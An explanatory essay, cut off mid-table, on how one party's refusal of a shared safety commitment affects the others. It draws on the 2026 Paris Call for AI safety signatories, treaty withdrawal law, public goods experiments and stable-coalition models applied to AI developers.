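# When some parties decline agreed safety commitments: effects on the others, in international forums and among AI developers

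## Ways of declining a shared safety commitment

On 9 November 2026 President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted a meeting that ended with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a declaration in which governments and companies promised to evaluate the most advanced AI models, report serious incidents and share early warnings. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states and ten companies as signatories, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026).

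States and companies often agree on a safety commitment that one important party then declines, accepts only in part, or later abandons. How this affects the parties that stay is disputed. Here, a forum is a standing body, summit series, treaty or voluntary framework in which parties agree on shared commitments. A refuser is a party that others asked to take on such a commitment and that declined all or part of it, or later left. The remaining members are the parties that are still bound by the commitment or still pledge to keep it.

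### Forms of refusal

The simplest way to decline a commitment is not to sign it. Reuters reported that the United States and Britain did not sign a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI at an AI summit in Paris in February 2025. The United States gave no immediate reason. HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* quotes a British spokesperson as saying that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. Britain still agreed with much of the statement, and it signed other agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity the same day.

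Some commitments are divided into chapters that a party can sign separately. In 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI signed the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but not the chapters on transparency and copyright.

A reservation has a similar effect inside a treaty. When it joins, a state declares that a certain provision will not apply to it, or will apply only in a modified form. *Exiting Treaties* (Helfer, 2005), a law-review article on how states leave agreements, describes how Caribbean states withdrew from a human rights treaty and then tried to ratify it again with a reservation about the death penalty.

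A party can also sign a commitment and then not keep it. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention that bans biological weapons and went on developing them in secret. This form is the hardest for outsiders to detect, because the party is still listed as a signatory.

In a forum that decides by consensus, one member can block an agreement for everyone. Russia did this in August 2022, when it rejected the final document of a conference reviewing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Unlike the other ways of declining, blocking leaves the willing parties with no new agreement to keep unless they draw one up elsewhere.

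Finally, a party can withdraw. International law requires a state to perform in good faith the treaties it has ratified, and accepts only narrow excuses for not doing so. Yet most modern treaties, as Helfer points out, contain a clause that lets a party leave. The party doesn't need the others' consent, and often a formal notice is enough. Leaving ends the state's future obligations, but it does not cancel obligations that arose earlier or excuse earlier violations. The clauses vary in how far they restrict exit, and a few treaties have none, which may mean that the parties cannot lawfully leave.

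In Good Authority, the political scientists Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas describe three ways to leave a treaty under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties: under the treaty's own withdrawal terms, with the agreement of all parties, or after a fundamental change in the circumstances on which the parties' consent rested. International organizations seem to be looser in practice. The two know of none that has refused to let a member leave, even where its founding treaty had no withdrawal terms.

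Helfer distinguishes leaving a treaty from breaching it. A state that leaves by the rules faces different sanctions and reputational damage from one that stays and breaks them. Its departure may discredit the treaty in the eyes of others, but by announcing it and opening itself to scrutiny, the state also shows some respect for the rules. It may also intend to return. The United States left the International Labour Organization and UNESCO, the UN's cultural body, in the 1970s and 1980s to press them to change, and later rejoined both. According to Good Authority, states want to negotiate change in two-thirds of withdrawals from international organizations, and half of the states that withdraw come back.

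A voluntary AI framework has little of this legal structure. A treaty binds the states that ratify it, but no law obliges a company to accept the commitments in a voluntary framework, even where a law backs the framework. Companies can sign alongside governments. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* describes the Paris Call, one such framework, as non-binding. Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026), a report on the White House accord of September 2026, uses the phrase "morally binding", which implies that the accord is not legally binding. Voluntary frameworks usually have no ratification, notice period or court. This makes it hard to distinguish exit from breach, because a company that quietly stops doing what it promised violates no treaty and may never announce that it has left.

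Published versions of the same commitment can differ in wording. In the English text of the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026) on the French presidency's site, the signatories call for immediate results in transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification. The version published the same day by the Prime Minister of Canada lacks the word "verification" in that sentence. Treaty-makers avoid this problem by fixing an authentic text. Without one, it is harder to establish what a party has refused.

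### What absence from a list proves

The published lists of signatories also differ. Canada's list had six states and ten companies. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine states and nine companies. The Dutch list adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but does not include the Japanese developer Sakana AI.

One possible explanation is a clerical mistake. The nine states are France and the eight whose leaders took part in the meeting, according to the French communiqué reported in ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), so an official may have copied an attendance list. Another is that three governments added their names after Canada published its page. That page describes the declaration as open to new endorsements, and Global News also names Japan among the first endorsers.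 The evidence for Britain is thinner, since 10 Downing Street's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026) describes the Prime Minister as joining a call, which fits either explanation.

So a missing name may mean that the party refused, has not yet decided, signed a day late, or was never asked. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* names Google and Meta among the absent without reporting whether they were invited. Attendance does not settle the question either. By the French count, executives from only seven companies took part, but more than seven companies signed. The United States seems more likely to have refused, since Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussions and his government presumably had the chance to sign, though it could still sign later. Britain's decision in February 2025 is much clearer because a spokesperson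 explained it.

It also matters which text the party declined. When the United States and Britain turned down the 2025 summit statement, both had already signed the Council of Europe's treaty on AI and human rights. The Government of Canada's *Canada signs the Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists them among its 13 signatories as of 11 February that year. China is not among the 13, but the Canadian Prime Minister's Office (2025) lists it among the countries behind the summit statement. A government that seems to refuse AI safety commitments in general, judging by one list, can therefore appear as a supporter on the other.

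### Free riding

Free riding means benefiting from others' efforts without contributing. It is the usual reason to expect one refusal to cause trouble, and it applies to safety insofar as safety is a shared benefit. If one developer's model helps an attacker or escapes its operator's control, the public is harmed, and customers and regulators may lose confidence in every developer, including the careful ones. Relatedly, the Paris signatories declare, in the text on Government.nl, that no state, company or international organization can manage all these risks alone.

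An invented example shows the incentive to decline. Suppose that each of ten developers can run safety tests that cost it 3 units, and that each developer's tests reduce the risk of a damaging accident by an amount worth 1 unit to each of the ten. If all ten test, each comes out 7 ahead (10 − 3). If one stops, it saves 3 and loses 1, so it ends up with 9, while the nine that still test fall to 6. Each developer gains 2 by stopping, whatever the others do, but if all ten stop, each ends up with zero. Because the nine are still better off at 6 than at zero, one defection does not by itself give them a reason to abandon the whole scheme.

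Real safety work only partly fits this picture. Some of its benefits go to the developer doing it, which may test its models because its customers want reliable ones. Others, such as confidential alerts, go only to members of a scheme. Signatories of the Paris Call agreed to put non-sensitive evaluation findings in a public repository, which Google and Meta could read without contributing anything. The signatories also promised to improve how they share warnings about serious incidents, and in principle they could keep some of those warnings among themselves.

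Refusing to sign a commitment is also different from free riding on it. A company can refuse to sign and still test its models as thoroughly as the signatories do, while a signatory can free ride by doing nothing to carry out the commitment. Identifying the free riders therefore requires looking at what companies do.

### Three kinds of spillover

A spillover is a change that a refusal causes beyond the refuser's own conduct. It can affect the remaining members' compliance, their dealings with the refuser, or other forums. Studies often measure one of these effects, and people then cite them as evidence of another.

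After one party refuses a commitment, the remaining members may keep their own commitments less well, or better. Measuring this requires a record of what they do, such as the tests they run or the incidents they report, before and after the refusal. It also requires a comparison, perhaps with a similar agreement that nobody refused, because compliance may have been falling anyway. Good Authority reports that governments are more likely to withdraw from an organization once their preferences have moved away from the average member's, and such a disagreement could weaken the organization even if nobody left.

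Membership counts are a poor substitute for a record of how well states keep the rules, since a state can remain a member and do less, or leave and carry on as before. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas cite research which found that the withdrawal of founding members can speed an organization's collapse and lead others to leave, but this finding doesn't show how well the remaining members kept the rules. Counts of exits can also include states that didn't choose to leave. Of the 488 exits from international organizations that the two researchers record between 1914 and 2022, 101 were suspensions imposed by the other members.

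Refusal can also spill over onto dealings with the refuser, because other parties may trust it less and so sign fewer agreements with it or demand stricter terms. This effect can be measured by comparing the refuser's later agreements with the remaining members to its agreements with parties that had no stake in the commitment it abandoned. Good Authority describes effects of this kind when it links exit to a country's perceived political risk, to investor confidence and to its future cooperation with others. Such a finding would not show that the remaining members had begun to cheat, though summarizing it as "exit damages cooperation" could give that impression. If anything, members who punish a refuser may be showing that they still care about the commitment.

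Refusal in one forum can also affect other forums. Iceland left the International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling in 1992 and, with other pro-whaling states, set up the North Atlantic Marine Mammal Commission. Helfer shows that exit led to rival or parallel arrangements in several cases, including this one. To measure such effects, researchers would track what parties sign, fund or vote for in the second forum. They would also need some reason to think that the refusal in the first forum caused the change, because a common cause can produce the same pattern. In January 2026, for example, President Trump announced that the United States would withdraw from 66 international institutions, of which Good Authority counts six as formal intergovernmental organizations. In a dataset, this single decision could look like refusal spreading from one institution to the next.

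### Four views of what follows

Some predict that a refusal weakens everyone else's compliance, because many parties are conditional cooperators, who do their part only if enough others do theirs. Others predict that the remaining parties can carry on if there are enough of them to form a minimum viable coalition, the smallest group of compliers whose members are better off than if nobody complied. Those who want the forum to impose consequences for refusal argue that a party that loses nothing by declining has little reason to join, and that its example will tempt others. Those who would loosen the terms reply that an important party may do more for safety inside a weaker agreement than outside a strict one.

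## The view that one refusal weakens everyone else's compliance

In the example of the ten developers, the nine that keep testing after one stops are still better off than if nobody tested. Those who expect one refusal to undo a commitment think this calculation leaves out how the nine will react. The nine may resent paying for tests when another company does not, or lose customers to that company. They may also conclude that refusing has few consequences, or that a rule its own founder has rejected no longer deserves respect.

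### Why a refusal might spread

Conditional cooperation, or doing one's part only if enough others do, is the most common behavior in social dilemmas like this one, according to Li and Noussair's *Conditional cooperation and group size* (2023). Each of the ten developers would have gained 2 units by stopping even before anyone refused, so something other than money kept them testing, perhaps a sense that they were sharing a burden fairly, which a refusal damages. Kurzban (2001) describes a similar motive, a reluctance to be "free ridden" by giving much more than others do on average.

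A party that is willing to keep complying may also stop because it loses too much to those that refuse. Suppose that a developer that skips the tests releases its models sooner and so takes 1 unit of business from every developer that tests. With one refuser, each of the other nine ends up with 5 instead of 6 (9 − 3 − 1). With four refusers, each of the remaining six ends up at −1 (6 − 3 − 4) and would do better if nobody tested. Without the lost business, those six would still be 3 ahead. States may lose security instead, since a government that gives up a weapon is more exposed to a rival that keeps it. Only parties that compete with the refuser have this reason to stop, so it doesn't apply to a developer that sells in a different market.

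Members may also learn from a refusal. Before anyone has refused, they can only guess whether doing so would damage their reputation, lose them contracts or bring sanctions. For example, a member might gain 2 units by ceasing to comply but see an even chance of a penalty worth 5. The expected penalty is 2.5, so it keeps complying. Then another member refuses and nothing happens. If the first member now puts the chance of a penalty at one in five, the expected penalty falls to 1 and it stops complying too. A refusal that others punished would have the opposite effect. Who refused also matters, because a small state learns little about how others would treat a small state from seeing a superpower go unpunished.

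Finally, the commitment may lose authority. *Normative Equivalence in human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026) describes a social norm as resting on both what people expect others to do and what they believe others think one ought to do. Any refusal affects what members expect others to do. When a founder or leader rejects the commitment, members may also doubt that anyone still thinks they ought to keep it. Consistent with this, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas cite research in which the withdrawal of founding members speeds an organization's collapse. But founders often pay a large part of the budget, so lost funding could also explain the collapse.

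The view is strongest when these mechanisms work together. When a company leaves because it is losing customers, the remaining members have another free rider to resent and also see that leaving went unpunished. The commitment can then collapse even if no single mechanism is powerful.

### Conditional cooperation in the laboratory

Most of the experimental evidence concerns conditional cooperation, which economists usually study by having volunteers play a public goods game for small sums of money. Each player receives some tokens and decides how many to put into a common pot, keeping the rest. The experimenter increases the pot and divides it equally among all players, including those who gave nothing.

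In *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) gave each member of a four-person group 20 tokens. Each token put into a shared pot returned 0.4 tokens to each of the four, so a player lost 0.6 tokens by contributing one, while the group as a whole gained 0.6. If all four contributed everything, each would end up with 32 tokens instead of 20.

The players first chose an amount to give without knowing what the others would do. They then filled in a table stating how much they would give for each average contribution by the others, from 0 to 20 tokens. In each group, a die roll picked one player whose table would determine their contribution, based on the amounts the other three had chosen. Any line of the table could therefore cost the player real money. The experimenters ran the game only once, so nobody could gain by building a reputation. A player who cared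 only about money would have written zero on every line.

Of the 44 students, 13 did that. Another 22 were conditional cooperators, whose contributions rose with those of the others. Only four of them matched the others exactly. Most gave somewhat less, and 11.9% of the conditional cooperators' entries were higher than the others' average. Six students roughly matched the others up to 10 tokens but gave less and less beyond that, and the last three fitted none of these patterns.

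The sample is small, but other experimenters have found a similar mix. A brain-stimulation study, *The Role of the Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, classed 53.6% of its placebo group as conditional cooperators and 21.4% as free riders. If free riders are as common as Fischbacher and colleagues found, about three in four randomly formed groups of four would contain at least one person who refuses to contribute from the start.

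### How contributions decay

When the same people play a public goods game repeatedly, their contributions usually fall. Fischbacher and colleagues suggest this happens because free riders pull the average down and conditional cooperators then give a little less than the new average, which lowers it again.

A small example shows the size of each effect. Suppose every willing player gives 10 tokens in the first round and, in each later round, 90% of the average that the other players gave in the previous round. A refuser always gives zero. The table shows what each willing player gives.

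| Round | Four players, no refuser | Four players, one refuser | Ten players, one refuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 9.0 | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| 3 | 8.1 | 3.6 | 6.4 |
| 4 | 7.3 | 2.2 | 5.1 |
| 5 | 6.6 | 1.3 | 4.1 |
| 6 | 5.9 | 0.8 | 3.3 |

In the group of four with one refuser, each willing player sees two others give 10 tokens and one give nothing, an average of 6.7. Each willing player then gives 90% of that, or 6, in the next round. By the sixth round, they give less than one token each. In a group of ten, one refuser lowers the average less, so contributions fall more slowly.

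Contributions fall even without a refuser, because everyone gives slightly less than the others did. So if members of a forum do less after one party refuses, the refusal may not be the cause. The result also depends on whom the players compare themselves with. If the three willing players ignored the refuser and compared themselves only with each other, their contributions would follow the first column. Members of a forum may similarly judge their effort against that of their allies or closest competitors, and care little about the average.

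Real players give up more slowly than the example suggests. In the placebo group of the brain-stimulation study, the average contribution fell from 4.93 in the first round to 3.14 in the tenth, or about 5% per round. One reason may be inertia, since Mutzner and colleagues found that players' contributions depended on their own earlier behavior as well as on the group's.

### Adding a player who never contributes

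A fall in contributions may mean that players are reacting to free riders, or just that they are learning that giving loses them money. The economics paper *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments* describes the relative importance of confusion and social motives in this decline as an open question. To separate the two, the researchers had people play with computers, which removes most social reasons to give.

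Researchers can also control what one player does and watch the others. Suri and Watts (2011), in *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, recruited people online for games with 24 positions. Each player shared a pot with five neighbors for ten rounds and saw after every round what each neighbor had given. In 30 of the games, a computer secretly played four positions and gave either everything or nothing in every round. The researchers placed these four so that nearly every human player had exactly one of them as a neighbor.

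The human players gave less when the computer players gave nothing, and more when the computer players gave everything. This is better evidence of conditional cooperation than a decline in contributions alone would be, because players who were only learning that giving loses money would have given less in both kinds of game.

In *One bad apple?*, De Oliveira, Croson and Eckel (2014) first identified which participants were selfish and which were conditional cooperators, then put them in groups with different mixes. The selfish players gave less, and their presence led the conditional cooperators to give less too. This effect grew with the number of selfish players. Telling players the mix of types in their group did not change these results, which suggests that they were reacting to what others gave and not to knowing that a selfish person was present. If the same is true of companies, one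 that declines to sign a commitment but tests as carefully as the signatories should do little to weaken the others' compliance through this mechanism.

The most recent of these experiments found almost no effect. Mutzner and colleagues grouped three people with a computer program for ten rounds. The program gave everything, gave nothing, or matched the group's previous average. In all three cases, the average contribution started at roughly 40 to 50 tokens out of 100 and drifted down to between 30 and 40. Groups whose program gave nothing contributed slightly more than groups whose program matched the average. With 236 participants spread over several conditions, the researchers could rule out a large effect but not a small one.

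The difference may come from what the players could see. Suri and Watts showed players what each neighbor had given, whereas Mutzner and colleagues showed only the group's total, so nobody could tell that one member was giving nothing. The experiments also differ in other ways, and nobody has shown that visibility is the reason. If it is, a public refusal should do more harm than secret cheating like the Soviet Union's, at least until others discover the cheating.

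There is less evidence that the damage spreads from one player to the next. In another 20 games, Suri and Watts placed the fully generous computer players in adjacent pairs and found no positive effect on people two steps away. They did not repeat this test with players who gave nothing, so refusal might spread further than generosity does. They also found that people with two fully generous neighbors gave less than people with one, apparently because the extra generosity tempted them to free ride. A forum that recruits especially cooperative members to make up for one that refuses could have the same problem.

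### What compliers owe when others do less

People may not be entitled to do less when others do less, even if that is how they behave. Philosophers discuss this as a problem of partial compliance. The chapter *Taking up the slack?* describes the typical case, in which many agents can avert a harm by acting together, each knows their fair share of the work, and some shirk.

The philosopher Liam Murphy argues in *The demands of beneficence* (1993) that when some people don't do their part, the others still owe only their fair share. His compliance condition is that a duty to do good should not become more demanding because fewer people are expected to fulfil it. Each person must do as much good as possible, but only up to the sacrifice that would be required if everyone complied. In *Moral demands in nonideal theory* (2000), Murphy uses this idea to argue that a duty to do as much good as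 possible without this limit seems absurdly demanding because it unfairly makes those who comply give up more when others do not.

Suppose the ten developers owe 3 units each to a joint fund for safety research, and one refuses to pay. On Murphy's view, the other nine still owe 3 each, and the fund ends up 3 units short. If they must cover the shortfall, they owe about 3.33 each. The difference grows with the number of refusers. If nine refuse, the last developer owes 3 units on Murphy's view and 30 if it must cover the shortfall.

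A blog post, *fair shares and others responsibilities* (2008), objects that people in desperate need should not have to suffer for others' moral failings either. Their suffering is also far more serious than the extra burden on those who help. This objection is most convincing when the extra burden is small and the harm is great. It does not imply that the last developer must bear a burden of 30.

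The objection seems stronger for safety commitments than for a cost-sharing deal that affects only its members. An unsafe model can harm people who had no part in the agreement, and it would be odd to tell them they must bear the risk so that developers can treat each other fairly. But a party that expects the others to do its share has even less reason to do it. Some shares are also hard for others to take over. For example, nine developers can put more money into a research fund, but they cannot test a tenth company's unreleased model without its permission.

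Neither answer lets a complier do less than its original share merely because others have stopped. Murphy therefore gives little support to the conditional cooperators in the laboratory. One exception follows from his principle. If a measure works only when everyone takes part, one party's share may achieve nothing once another has refused, and the complier could do more good by using those resources elsewhere.

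### How far a forum resembles the laboratory

Fischbacher and colleagues expected free riding to be pervasive "under conditions of anonymous interactions". But members of a forum know who the others are and will probably deal with them again. They can ask a refuser for its reasons, offer it something in return, or agree among themselves to carry on. When players in public goods games can talk, they usually give more, and their contributions fall more slowly or not at all. Experimenters have also let groups vote to bind all their members, which removes the fear of contributing alone.

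In the basic game, players can also respond to a free rider only by giving less themselves, which hurts the other cooperators as much as the free rider. Some of the decay may therefore come from cooperators who want to punish a free rider and have no better means. In the experiments reported in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999), players could pay to reduce each other's earnings. They punished free riders heavily, although they gained nothing material from it. The further a player fell below the group's standard, the more the others punished that player.

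The threat of exclusion can also stop cooperators from following a bad example. Two studies by Kerr, Rumble and colleagues, reported in *How many bad apples does it take to spoil the whole barrel?* (2009), found that the threat was enough to counter the influence of a few uncooperative members but not of a majority. It may also work better in small groups. This counts against the idea that a single refusal is enough to bring down a forum, provided the remaining members value their place in it. The threat can work even if the refuser doesn't care about exclusion, because it only has to deter those who might follow.

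In other respects, laboratory results may understate the harm of refusal. The students in Zurich earned about $21 on average, and a free rider could not take their customers or threaten their security. A company under heavy competitive pressure might abandon a commitment even if its managers would have been generous players in the game.

### Telling the mechanisms apart

The standard public goods game can test only for conditional cooperation. Players don't lose business to free riders, they know in advance from the rules what they will lose by giving nothing, and there is no founder or leader who could reject the arrangement. Evidence on the other mechanisms has to come from real agreements.

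Records of treaties and international organizations show who left and when, so they can show whether departures tend to follow one another. Any of the mechanisms could produce this pattern, but the details may help distinguish them. If more states leave after a founder's exit than after a minor member's, the commitment may have lost authority, or the organization may have lost its main source of money. If exits follow unpunished exits more often than punished ones, members are probably learning that refusal carries little penalty. If only the refuser's rivals stop complying, they are more likely protecting themselves. These records reveal little about conditional cooperation, because membership doesn't reliably indicate compliance.

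Voluntary industry schemes can be more informative on that point when companies or regulators publish figures on accidents or emissions. Researchers can then look for changes in members' conduct after a refusal, and check whether the refuser's closest competitors reduced their compliance most. If a scheme has never punished anyone, though, it is hard to tell whether members learned anything from one more refusal, since they may already have known that they could leave with little consequence.

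AI developers are few, and their record of shared commitments is short. Outsiders can see who signs and who publishes test results, but often not how carefully a company tests its models before release. Some companies state in their policies that their safeguards may depend on what rivals do, which is direct evidence that they worry about falling behind. These statements are weaker evidence of why a company later relaxes its safeguards. A company that did so because it saw that nobody punishes those who refuse could still cite competition, which is a more respectable reason.

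## The view that the others can carry on without the refuser

Parties that resent a refusal may still have good reason to keep their commitments, as the nine remaining developers did in the earlier example. On this view, the number of parties that remain is what matters.

### The smallest group that gains

Schelling's *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973) analyzes either-or choices that affect other people, such as whether to join a group of whalers that limits its catch. In the relevant case, everyone has the same payoffs and the same incentive to free ride. The minimum viable coalition, k, is the smallest number of cooperators who are better off than if nobody cooperated. If k is the whole population, only an agreement that includes everyone is worth signing. If k is smaller, some people can refuse and the rest still gain, although they may resent the free riders,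 who gain more.

How many refusers a group can tolerate depends partly on how much they harm the others. Shipowners who want a lighthouse need only enough contributors to share the cost, because ships whose owners don't contribute can use the light without dimming it. But whalers who limit their catch, however many there are, won't benefit from doing so if enough other ships hunt without limit.

Schelling also imagined a harbor that clogs when more than 40 vessels use it. If there are 100 shipowners, 90 of them can solve the problem by each sailing a third of the time, which puts 30 of their vessels in the harbor alongside those of the 10 owners who don't take part. If there are 120 owners, all of them must take part, since a third of 120 is already 40. A group that could tolerate ten refusers can therefore become unable to tolerate any, just because more parties have arrived.

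### When a coalition is stable

Members may leave a coalition that benefits them, because each may do even better outside it. In the early 1990s economists began to study this problem in environmental treaties, which no outside authority can enforce. Two early papers were Carraro and Siniscalco's *Strategies for the international protection of the environment* (1993) and Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994).

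In the usual version of the model, each country first decides whether to sign. The signatories then do what is best for the group, while every other country acts in its own interest. A coalition is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. It must also be profitable, meaning that its members are better off than if nobody cooperated.

To illustrate these conditions, suppose that six developers are considering a safety practice. Each adopter loses 10 units, and every developer, adopter or not, gains 3 units for each developer that adopts it. With three adopters, each would lose 1 unit overall (9 − 10), but with four, each would gain 2 (12 − 10), so the minimum viable coalition is four.

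If all six developers adopt the practice, each gains 8. A developer that then drops out saves 10 and loses only 3, so it comes out 7 ahead if the other five continue. They will, because each still gains 5. A second developer can leave for the same reason. If a third left, the remaining three would lose money and give up the practice, so the one that left would end up with nothing instead of 2. Neither of the two outsiders wants to join, because that would cut its gain from 12 to 5. The practice can therefore survive at most two refusals, which leaves a stable group of four.

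*The Problem of Maintaining Compliance within Stable Coalitions* (McEvoy, Murphy and colleagues, 2008) proves that with identical parties and payoffs of this kind, the smallest profitable coalition is the only stable one. Its size is the cost of contributing divided by the benefit that each contribution brings to a single party, rounded up, as Burger and Kolstad (2009) explain in *Voluntary Public Goods Provision, Coalition Formation, and Uncertainty*. In the example, 10 divided by 3 is 3.3, so the coalition has four members.

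This rule doesn't depend on the total number of parties. With 200 developers and the same costs and benefits, the stable coalition would still have four members. It would produce about 2% of the gains from universal adoption, compared with two-thirds with six developers. This fits Barrett's conclusion that such agreements achieve little when many countries share a resource. But Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Co-operation*, found that, depending on the problem, three countries can be too many to sustain full cooperation or 200 can be few enough.

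In this model, the more valuable a practice is, the fewer developers adopt it. If each adopter gave every developer 6 units instead of 3, two adopters would be enough to make the practice profitable, and the other four developers would stay out. Burger and Kolstad conclude more generally that broad coalitions are likely only when they do the least good.

Members can also pay outsiders to join. A fifth adopter would lose 7 units, but each of the four existing adopters would gain 3, or 12 in total, so they could cover its loss and have 5 left over. Carraro and Siniscalco found that payments like this can enlarge a coalition, but only if countries commit themselves in some way. Without a commitment, any of the original four could leave once the fifth had joined, because the practice would still be profitable for the four that remained.

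### What the others do when one leaves

The prediction that coalitions will be small depends on the assumption that a country thinking of leaving expects the other members to stay, as Carraro and Siniscalco (1997) state explicitly in *International Environmental Agreements*. Tulkens (1997), in *Co-operation vs. Free Riding in International Environmental Affairs*, contrasts this pessimistic work with more optimistic work in which a coalition of all countries can be stable. The optimistic models usually assume that if some members leave, the rest abandon their joint effort. Under that assumption, any one of the six developers would get 8 units by staying and nothing by leaving, so it would stay.

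Finus (2008), in *Game Theoretic Research on the Design of International Environmental Agreements*, objects that this punishment is so strong that the optimistic models can hardly explain why global environmental cooperation has gone so badly. But the comparison also shows a drawback to carrying on after a refusal, which is that a party loses less by refusing if it knows the others will continue. Members that would give up after one refusal have a better chance of preventing it, but they lose more if it happens anyway.

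Other possibilities lie between these extremes. A country might consider who else would leave or join after it left. Those outside an agreement might also form a second one. Carraro and Siniscalco describe models with several coalitions, including one in which 15 identical countries split into groups of nine and six. The two outsiders in the developer example couldn't profitably do the same, since adopting the practice would bring each of them 6 more units at a cost of 10.

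### Lost business and the least careful developer

So far the refusers have taken no business from the adopters. If each refuser instead takes business worth d units from every adopter, and s developers adopt the practice, each adopter ends up with 3s − 10 − d(6 − s). The table shows the result for different values of d. The last column covers a different case, in which the practice works only if everyone adopts it.

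| Adopters | No lost business | d = 2 | d = 6 | Works only if all adopt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1 | −7 | −19 | −10 |
| 4 | 2 | −2 | −10 | −10 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | −1 | −10 |
| 6 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Four adopters are enough only if d is at most 1, and five are enough only if d is at most 5. At d = 2, the group can therefore continue the practice after one refusal but not two, and at d = 6 it needs all six adopters.

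People who expect one refusal to undo a commitment and people who expect the others to carry on could therefore accept the same model and disagree only about d. It is likely to be large if the practice delays releases by months and customers switch easily to the newest model, and small if customers prefer a developer that tests its models carefully. Similarly, in climate policy, emissions cuts in one country can raise emissions elsewhere, for example because factories move. *International Games on Climate Change Control* accounts for this leakage and finds that the size of the coalition depends on how strongly countries' emissions decisions affect each other.

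The two sides may also disagree about how the parties' efforts combine. The example assumes that each adopter makes everyone somewhat safer, whatever the others do, which is plausible for tests that prevent accidents with a developer's own models. But if six developers can each build a model that would help terrorists make a weapon, and one releases its model to the public, the other five achieve almost nothing by holding theirs back, because the terrorists gain little from a second model. This is the case in the last column of the table. Safety research that anyone can use is more like the lighthouse, because one party's refusal to fund it doesn't make the findings less useful.

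One refusal could therefore defeat one promise in a declaration without harming another. Signatories of the Paris Call can usefully report their own incidents whether or not Google and Meta do, but a promise to keep some capability out of circulation would work only if every company that has it joined.

The reason for refusing also differs when safety depends on the least careful developer. If the other five adopt the practice, the sixth saves 10 units by refusing but loses the 18 it would have received, so it has no reason to free ride. It might still refuse because it doubts that the others will keep their word, or because it thinks the danger is exaggerated. Schelling similarly distinguishes good outcomes that last once everyone expects them from those that need an enforceable contract or some other control. Reassurance and better evidence may be enough to bring in a developer that refuses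 out of doubt, but they won't persuade one that gains from refusing.

### Treaties that wait for enough members

A party that wants to cooperate may fear that too few others will join. Many treaties deal with this by taking effect only after a certain number of countries have ratified them. *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties* (Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice, 2009) reports that these minimum-participation clauses are especially common in treaties on shared resources such as the atmosphere. In the paper's model, countries first agree on the minimum and then decide whether to join, and the clause sustains a coalition of some but not all countries.

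If d is 2, for instance, the six developers could agree that the practice binds nobody until five have signed. A developer that signed early would then risk nothing if only two others followed. The agreement could instead require all six to sign. Each developer would then know that the others would not adopt the practice unless it signed too, so none could hope to benefit by staying out.

Requiring everyone to join is risky when the parties differ. Suppose refusers take no business from adopters, but the practice costs one developer 20 units instead of 10. That developer would lose 2 units even if all six joined, so it refuses, and the other five get nothing. If the clause had required only five parties, those five would have gained 5 units each.

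The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 takes effect only when 44 named states, all of which had nuclear power or research reactors at the time, have ratified it. Any one of them can therefore block it, however many others ratify. India refused to sign and objected to being on the list. By the end of 2023, more than 170 states had ratified the treaty, but it was still not in force because it lacked ratifications from nine of the 44, including Russia, which had withdrawn its ratification that year.

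Between nuclear rivals, the loss of security from a refusal can make d high. Negotiators who believed this had a reason to insist on the list, so that the treaty would not bind anyone until all the important states had joined. The treaty may have helped to discourage testing even though the veto has kept it out of force. North Korea was the only state to announce a nuclear test between 1999 and 2023. However, several nuclear powers had stopped testing before 1996 and had other reasons not to resume.

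A treaty clause can also give a state a veto without naming that state. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, could take effect only after ratification by industrialized countries that together produced at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. Once the United States rejected the treaty, the others couldn't reach this share without Russia. Finus notes that several participants won concessions on their targets before the protocol took effect.

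*Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (2015), an experimental study, notes that almost all environmental treaties have a minimum participation clause, but that little is known about how well these clauses work. They protect members mainly at the start. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty doesn't end merely because its membership later falls below the number it needed to take effect, unless its text provides otherwise. Members that want to be free to stop if others leave have to write that into the agreement.

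### Groups that turn down a partial coalition

The main objection to this view is that people may not carry on even when they would gain from doing so. In Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl's *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games* (2009), students in Amsterdam played a public goods game in groups of four for 20 rounds, with 20 points each per round. Each contributed point returned 0.4 points to every player in some groups and 0.65 in others.

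Before contributing, each player decided whether to volunteer for an organization whose members had to put in all 20 points. The volunteers learned how many had volunteered and then voted on whether to form it. The organization formed only if every volunteer agreed, and its members shared a cost of 2 points. Players who hadn't volunteered could contribute whatever they liked. When nobody contributed, each player kept 20 points.

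An organization needed three members to be profitable with the lower return and two with the higher, so the stable-coalition model predicts organizations of those sizes. In the three-member organization, each member would earn about 23 points, while an outsider who gave nothing would earn 44. The table shows what each member would earn if outsiders gave nothing, and how often the volunteers went ahead.

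| Volunteers | Lower return: points per member | Lower return: went ahead | Higher return: points per member | Higher return: went ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 0% | 11.0 | 28% |
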